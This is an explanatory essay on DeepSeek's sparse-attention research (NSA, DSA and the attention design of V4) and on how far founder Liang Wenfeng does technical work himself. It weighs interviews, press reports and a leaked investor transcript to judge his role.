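For the AIME test, both models were first trained on 10 billion tokens of mathematical reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The scores are very low: on a set of 30 problems, 0.121 is about 3.6 correct answers and 0.046 about 1.4. Averaging 16 attempts per problem reduces the noise, but a gap of about two problems is weak evidence of how NSA would affect a strong reasoning model.

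The main comparison covers one model size and a short training run. The paper gives the amount of training text as 260 billion tokens in one place and 270 billion in another, which hardly matters because both models were trained on the same text. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 55 times as much. The baseline used GQA, but DeepSeek's own large models already used MLA, so the tests don't show whether NSA would have improved those models.

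### The award and the outside tests

The paper won a Best Paper award at ACL 2025, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where Yuan and colleagues presented it in Vienna on 29 July. It was one of four Best Papers, according to a summary of the award slides by Joanne, a user of the CSPaper forum. The association's website also marks *Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), as a Best Paper.

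Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) compares five kinds of attention in models with the same architecture and training data. At 128,000 tokens, NSA did clearly worse than full attention both in loss and on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts.

| Attention | Loss | RULER score |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.085 | 34.7 |
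| Latent Sparse Attention | 1.085 | 32.2 |
| PISA | 1.100 | 14.6 |
| NSA | 1.117 | 19.2 |
| Sliding window only | 1.154 | 3.0 |

The researchers were comparing their own design with NSA, and they limited every sparse method to about 2,560 keys per query. NSA's published settings would give it 9,728 entries at this length, counting summaries. If the limit included summaries, NSA used far fewer entries than its designers intended. Even so, the result suggests that DeepSeek's finding at 32,000 tokens may not hold for much longer texts.

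The speed-up has also been hard to reproduce, partly because DeepSeek released no official kernel with the paper. *Learning When to Attend* (2026) reports tests of an open-source version. That version retrieved every planted sentence at 64,000 tokens, as in DeepSeek's test, but ran slower than FlashAttention-2 in both the forward and backward passes when set up like Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers stress that their results don't contradict the original paper.

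One likely reason is the number of heads. In *Optimizing Native Sparse Attention with Latent Attention and Local Global Alternating Strategies*, Hu, Tan and colleagues point out that NSA's kernel can't use the chip fully when there are too few heads to process together. Qwen2.5-7B has seven heads in each group, compared with 16 in DeepSeek's test model. In the ACL 2026 version, they also report a variant that adds latent attention and alternates between local and global attention. It halves NSA's KV cache and matches or beats both NSA and full attention, though only in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

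*VideoNSA* (2025) applies NSA to video and finds that the compression gate stays high in most layers, while the selection and sliding-window gates weaken in later layers. Consecutive video frames are often similar, so compressed summaries may be more useful for video than for text.

*SSA* (2025) reports that switching all three branches of an NSA-trained model to full attention raises its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 191.3, which makes the model useless. Only the selection branch still works after the switch. A developer who trains a model with NSA therefore can't fall back on full attention when a task needs it.

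### DeepSeek Sparse Attention in V3.2

DeepSeek's first released model with sparse attention did not use NSA. V3.2, which the company released in experimental form in September 2025, uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). A small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{q}_{t,j}^{I}\cdot\mathbf{k}_s^{I}\right)$$

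The indexer has a few heads $j$ with their own short queries and keys, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model then attends only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but it uses 8-bit numbers and far less arithmetic than full attention.

DSA does three things the NSA paper had argued against. It selects single tokens instead of blocks, trains the indexer with an auxiliary loss, and adds sparsity to a model already trained with full attention. DeepSeek found ways around the objections. The auxiliary loss adjusts only the indexer, so it can't distort the rest of the model. The model also had plenty of time to adapt, because after a warm-up of 2.1 billion tokens for the indexer alone, DeepSeek trained the whole model with sparse attention on 943.7 billion tokens, more than three times what the NSA test models saw in their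 main training run.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* credits Yuan and colleagues with the point that several queries must share each key-value entry for the calculation to be efficient. V3.2 keeps MLA, which made this easy, and uses it in the form where all heads read the same compressed vector, so one choice of tokens serves every head.

V3.2's experimental version scored about the same as its predecessor on DeepSeek's benchmarks and in a public ranking based on users' preferences. It scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. Since DSA was the only change to the architecture, these results are stronger evidence for sparse attention in a large model than anything in the NSA paper, though DSA is a different design from NSA.

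### The attention design of V4

DeepSeek-V4 (2026) comes closer to NSA. It alternates between two kinds of layer. The first, Compressed Sparse Attention, merges the cache into one entry for every four tokens, and an indexer like the one in V3.2 picks the most relevant entries. The second, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and the model reads all the entries. In both, the model also reads the 128 most recent tokens uncompressed.

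The smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, has 21 layers of the first kind and 20 of the second, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, a layer of the first kind stores 262,144 entries and attends to 512 of them, while a layer of the second kind stores 8,192 entries and attends to all of them.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LAYERWISE REPACKING*, calculate that a query in V4's selective layers covers 250–500 times fewer positions than full attention at a million tokens. For V3.2 at 128,000 tokens, they calculate 64 times fewer. These counts leave out the indexer's work, so they overstate the gain in speed. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needs.

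V4 keeps DeepSeekMoE but replaces MLA, which stores one short vector per token, with a method that stores one 512-number vector for several tokens. V4 uses this vector directly as both key and value, without expanding it into separate keys and values for each head as MLA does. As in MLA, all heads share one stored vector, and only 64 of its numbers carry position. But merging tokens makes the cache harder to manage. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that each stored vector is valid only for the exact text that produced it, which complicates software that tries out several continuations at once.

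| | NSA | V3.2 | V4 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model selects | Blocks of 64 tokens | Single tokens | Entries covering four tokens each | Compressed entries |
| How many | 16 | 2,048 | 512 (Flash) or 1,024 (Pro) | 512 |
| What scores them | The compression branch | An indexer | An indexer | An indexer, shared between some layers |
| Separate sliding window | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
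| Uses MLA | No, GQA | Yes | No | No |
| Full attention first | No | Yes | Yes | No |

V4 therefore has all three of NSA's ingredients (summaries, selection and a sliding window), but arranges them differently. NSA uses summaries to find passages and then reads the original tokens, whereas V4 selects among the summaries and reads those instead of the originals. V4 also has no gates, because the recent tokens and the summaries go into a single attention step. *DeepSeek-V4* traces its selection method to DSA, so the link to NSA is partly inferred from the similar designs.

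Training with sparsity from the start took longer to reach a released model. V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro used it for longer. V4.1-Flash dropped this stage and trained its sparse attention from scratch on texts of 64,000 tokens. It also brought back selection by blocks. In the second half of the network, one layer picks the most promising blocks of eight entries. If it picks 2,048 blocks, later layers search only those 16,384 entries for the 512 they will read. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter.

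## What is known of Liang's own technical work

The papers don't show which parts of the work were Liang's. The other evidence consists of his own statements, descriptions by people who have interviewed or worked with him, and press articles. Some of the journalists inferred his role from the papers' author lists.

### What Liang has said

Liang gave his fullest account of DeepSeek's research in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek-V2 introduced MLA. Lily Yu (于丽丽) interviewed him for Waves (暗涌), a publication of the Chinese technology news company 36Kr. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*.

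When Yu asked where he was putting most of his energy, Liang said it went into "researching the next generation of large models", where many problems were still unsolved. He named research rather than the business, even though DeepSeek had just set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. He didn't say whether this meant running experiments himself or deciding which ones other people should run.

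He was more specific about MLA, which he credited to someone else. Yu had heard that the idea came from a young researcher's personal interest. Liang replied that the researcher had summarised how attention mechanisms were evolving and then "just thought to design an alternative". DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work.

Liang's story is good evidence that MLA was not his idea, since a founder has little reason to give away the credit for his company's best-known invention unless someone else deserves it. He did have something to gain from telling it, because DeepSeek recruits mainly young researchers and the story makes the company attractive to them. But DeepSeek itself also reportedly credits others. Soon after V3's release, Ben Jiang reported in *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'* that the company singles out Gao Huazuo and Zeng Wangding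 for "key innovations in the research of the MLA architecture".

The Korea Times (2025) carried the same passage, so it isn't a second source for the claim. It says Gao graduated in physics from Peking University in 2017 and Zeng began a master's degree at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in 2021. Either could be the young researcher, but neither report identifies who first had the idea. The Native Sparse Attention paper also lists Zeng, along with Liang, as a DeepSeek contact.

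Liang very probably made or approved the decision to give an untested idea a team and months of computing time, since he ran the company and told Yu that "we formed a team specifically for this". It is unknown whether he also worked on the design.

The decision may have mattered a great deal. One AI researcher told Yu that hardly anyone had successfully modified attention since its invention, and that most companies would reject such an idea for lack of confidence. This is an exaggeration, because other companies had already adopted GQA. Still, many Chinese developers at the time were copying the architecture of Meta's Llama models and had no reason to pay for months of work on a replacement.

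Liang explained to Yu why DeepSeek did pay for it. He estimated that China's best models needed twice as much computing power as the world's best because of weaker architectures and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data, or four times as much in total. He said a company that only wanted to build applications could accept this, but DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in general, and had to get stronger models out of limited resources.

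MLA and DeepSeekMoE both fit this reasoning. The reasoning is a technical judgement about where to look for improvements, and it is the best indication in Liang's own words of what he contributed to the two designs. But he gave it after both had succeeded, so it doesn't prove that he set the direction beforehand.

### How DeepSeek chooses its research

Liang described DeepSeek in 2024 as "entirely bottom-up". Managers generally didn't assign roles in advance. Researchers brought their own ideas and pulled in colleagues to discuss problems. Anyone could use the training cluster at any time without approval. If an idea showed promise, management then assigned people and chips to it.

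DeepSeek's researchers could explore whatever ideas they liked, but management decided which ones became large projects. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) went through this process, starting as one person's interest and later getting a dedicated team.

Unrestricted access to chips is unusual. According to *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, teams at China's established internet companies often compete for resources. ByteDance accused a former intern of sabotaging his colleagues' work to secure more computing power for his own team.

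Liang had described a similar approach a year earlier, in the month High-Flyer named its new AI company DeepSeek. In Yu (2023), *The Madness of High-Flyer*, he said that the way to develop good people was to give them important work and not interfere, and that innovation needed as little management as possible. He also said that the company had no written culture, and that everyone else took their guidelines from how a manager made decisions when problems came up.

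If Liang kept to this rule, he can't have directed every step of the papers he signed. He could still have influenced them heavily by asking questions, objecting to weak results and choosing which projects got more chips.

### What others say about his daily work

In her introduction to the 2024 interview, Yu wrote that Liang, like DeepSeek's other researchers, spent every day "reading papers, writing code, and participating in group discussions". Her statement that he wrote code is the most concrete public claim that he did hands-on technical work. She didn't say whether she had seen this herself or heard it from him or his staff.

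She also quoted several unnamed people in the industry and researchers at DeepSeek, who said Liang was strong both in building computing infrastructure and in designing models, which they considered very rare in Chinese AI. They said he could make accurate high-level judgements while "remaining stronger than first-line researchers in the details". They also credited him with a "terrifying ability to learn" and described him as more like a geek than a boss.

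This is high praise and specific about the kind of ability he has, but it includes no examples, such as an error he caught or an experiment he redesigned. The DeepSeek researchers were in a position to know, but they worked for him. The outsiders had less reason to flatter him but also less opportunity to watch him work. Yu combined their comments, so readers can't tell which group made the claim about details.

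His years at High-Flyer make some of the praise plausible. In the 2023 interview he described how the fund grew from one graphics card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and eventually 10,000. He said the main reason was curiosity about what AI could do, and that researchers who have run small experiments always want to run larger ones. Overseeing that growth would teach someone a good deal about computing infrastructure, but it doesn't show that he could design a language model.

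The Chinese trade outlet Zimu AI (字母AI, 2026) calls Liang both chief executive and chief technology officer in *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后*, an article about DeepSeek's recruitment. The second title is the outlet's description of what he does, and he is not known to hold that post. As evidence that he takes part in research, the outlet notes that he was the corresponding author of the R1 paper in *Nature* and of the Native Sparse Attention paper, but it doesn't mention that the second paper lists three other contacts.

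The same article compares Liang's approach to hiring with Elon Musk's, citing Liang's 2023 remark about preferring ability to experience. It also describes DeepSeek's interviews, in which candidates go through more than six rounds and face questions about their papers until they can no longer answer, but it doesn't report that Liang conducts any of them. The article is weak evidence of his daily work because it relies on author lists and an old interview.

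Zimu AI admires this arrangement but raises a useful objection to it. A founder can't indefinitely handle fundraising and strategy while also doing research and writing papers. The company's technical direction also comes to depend on one person's judgement, and if he is wrong, nobody can correct him.

Leiphone credits Liang himself with adding 6 trillion tokens of code and mathematics to the training data of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and with later passing R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models as an afterthought. It infers this from his authorship, but both projects had many authors, and the article offers no evidence that he did either personally.

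### The leaked investor meeting

In July 2026 a 42-page transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors began to circulate in China. According to the transcript, the meeting took place on 20 May and lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the document is authentic (Feng, 2026, *Low profile, high AI ambition*).

Huxiu (虎嗅, 2026), a Chinese business site that published the text, warned that software had transcribed the recording, AI had then edited the transcript, and nothing marked who was speaking. Names and numbers may be wrong. Yao Yun (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很"梁文锋"*, searched for the original audio and found none in public. Yao observed that many readers believed the document because it sounded like Liang. However, a competent forger could have imitated his manner from the Waves interviews.

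There are better reasons to think the transcript is broadly genuine. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li Lei and Wen Menghua, 2026) reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for both the meeting and the contents. In June, a month before the leak, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) had cited a source who said Liang told investors in an online meeting that DeepSeek cared only about work that made its models more intelligent. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (Elsewhere, 2026) collected 52 remarks from several sources and warned that the wording might differ slightly from the original. The remarks include the same research plan as the transcript.

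In that plan, the step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the step for 2026 is agents. Next comes continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Liang reportedly argued that AI can't replace an employee without it, because people would have to supply all the background for every task, and that nobody had yet found a good method. A model that could learn this way might then develop its own successor, and the last step is robots.

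In the same remarks, Liang placed video generation and 3D outside DeepSeek's main line of work and described the ability to handle images as a component of intelligence but not its core. This was a change from 2024, when he had named multimodality, which covers images and sound as well as text, as one of DeepSeek's three main bets. Elsewhere also reports him saying that the next model should first be useful to DeepSeek's own developers, which he considered the fastest way to AGI. DSec, a system for training agents that he co-authored four months later, fits these priorities.

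According to Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026), in *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）*, Liang spoke modestly about his own role, saying that he didn't decide everything alone and that his authority in the company rested on consensus. This conflicts with Zimu AI's account, which describes a company that depends on one man's judgement. But Liang was speaking to investors, who might well worry about such dependence. He also has the formal power to overrule his colleagues. Jiang and Chen reported that he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into a funding round of about 50 billion, which would let him keep directing the company.

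If the transcript is genuine, it is good evidence that Liang sets research priorities and can explain the technical reasons for them. But the published remarks are about strategy and management, and don't describe an experiment he ran or a design he worked on.

### What a founder's authorship means

Most of this evidence is consistent with Liang doing little research himself. His name may be on the papers only because he runs the company. Employees have good reason to speak well of their chief executive, and journalists like stories about founders who write code.

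People who argue that Liang does technical work himself usually point out that DeepSeek lists him under research and engineering, that he is a contact for particular papers, and that accounts of him have stayed much the same for years. The contact listings are the strongest evidence. The accounts are also consistent, as his statements about DeepSeek's research show.

| | May 2023 | July 2024 | May 2026 (leaked, unconfirmed) |
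|---|---|---|---|
| Where ideas come from | Staff, whom managers leave alone | Staff, who bring their own ideas | Staff, who have about half their time free |
| What managers do | Interfere little and set an example | Give promising ideas people and chips | Run formal projects and seek consensus |
| Performance targets | None | Not discussed | None |
| Priorities | Language models, then vision | Mathematics and code, multimodality, language | Agents, then continual learning |

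All three columns are Liang's own account, and the first is largely about High-Flyer because DeepSeek had barely started. They show that he has described the company consistently, but they don't independently confirm his description. The testimony about his daily work is also narrow, since the most detailed part comes from a single article.

Leiphone lists Liang as an author of the DeepSeek-V2 paper, but by his own account someone else came up with its main idea, MLA. His name on a paper therefore doesn't show that he invented what it describes. He may still have contributed more than money to MLA, since least is known about the months of work that followed the idea.

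Liang told Yu in 2024 that DeepSeek lost nothing by open-sourcing models and publishing papers, because secrecy gives only temporary protection against competitors. He said the company's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned. He added that researchers take great satisfaction in seeing others build on their work, and that publishing earns a company respect and attracts talent.

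On this view, papers are partly a reward for the people who wrote them, and a founder who claimed their ideas would spoil the reward. That gives Liang a reason to be careful with credit, as he was with MLA. But DeepSeek also benefits if people see him as a working researcher. Zimu AI argues that the best engineers want to work for someone who still does technical work, so his reputation helps DeepSeek recruit whether or not he fully deserves it.
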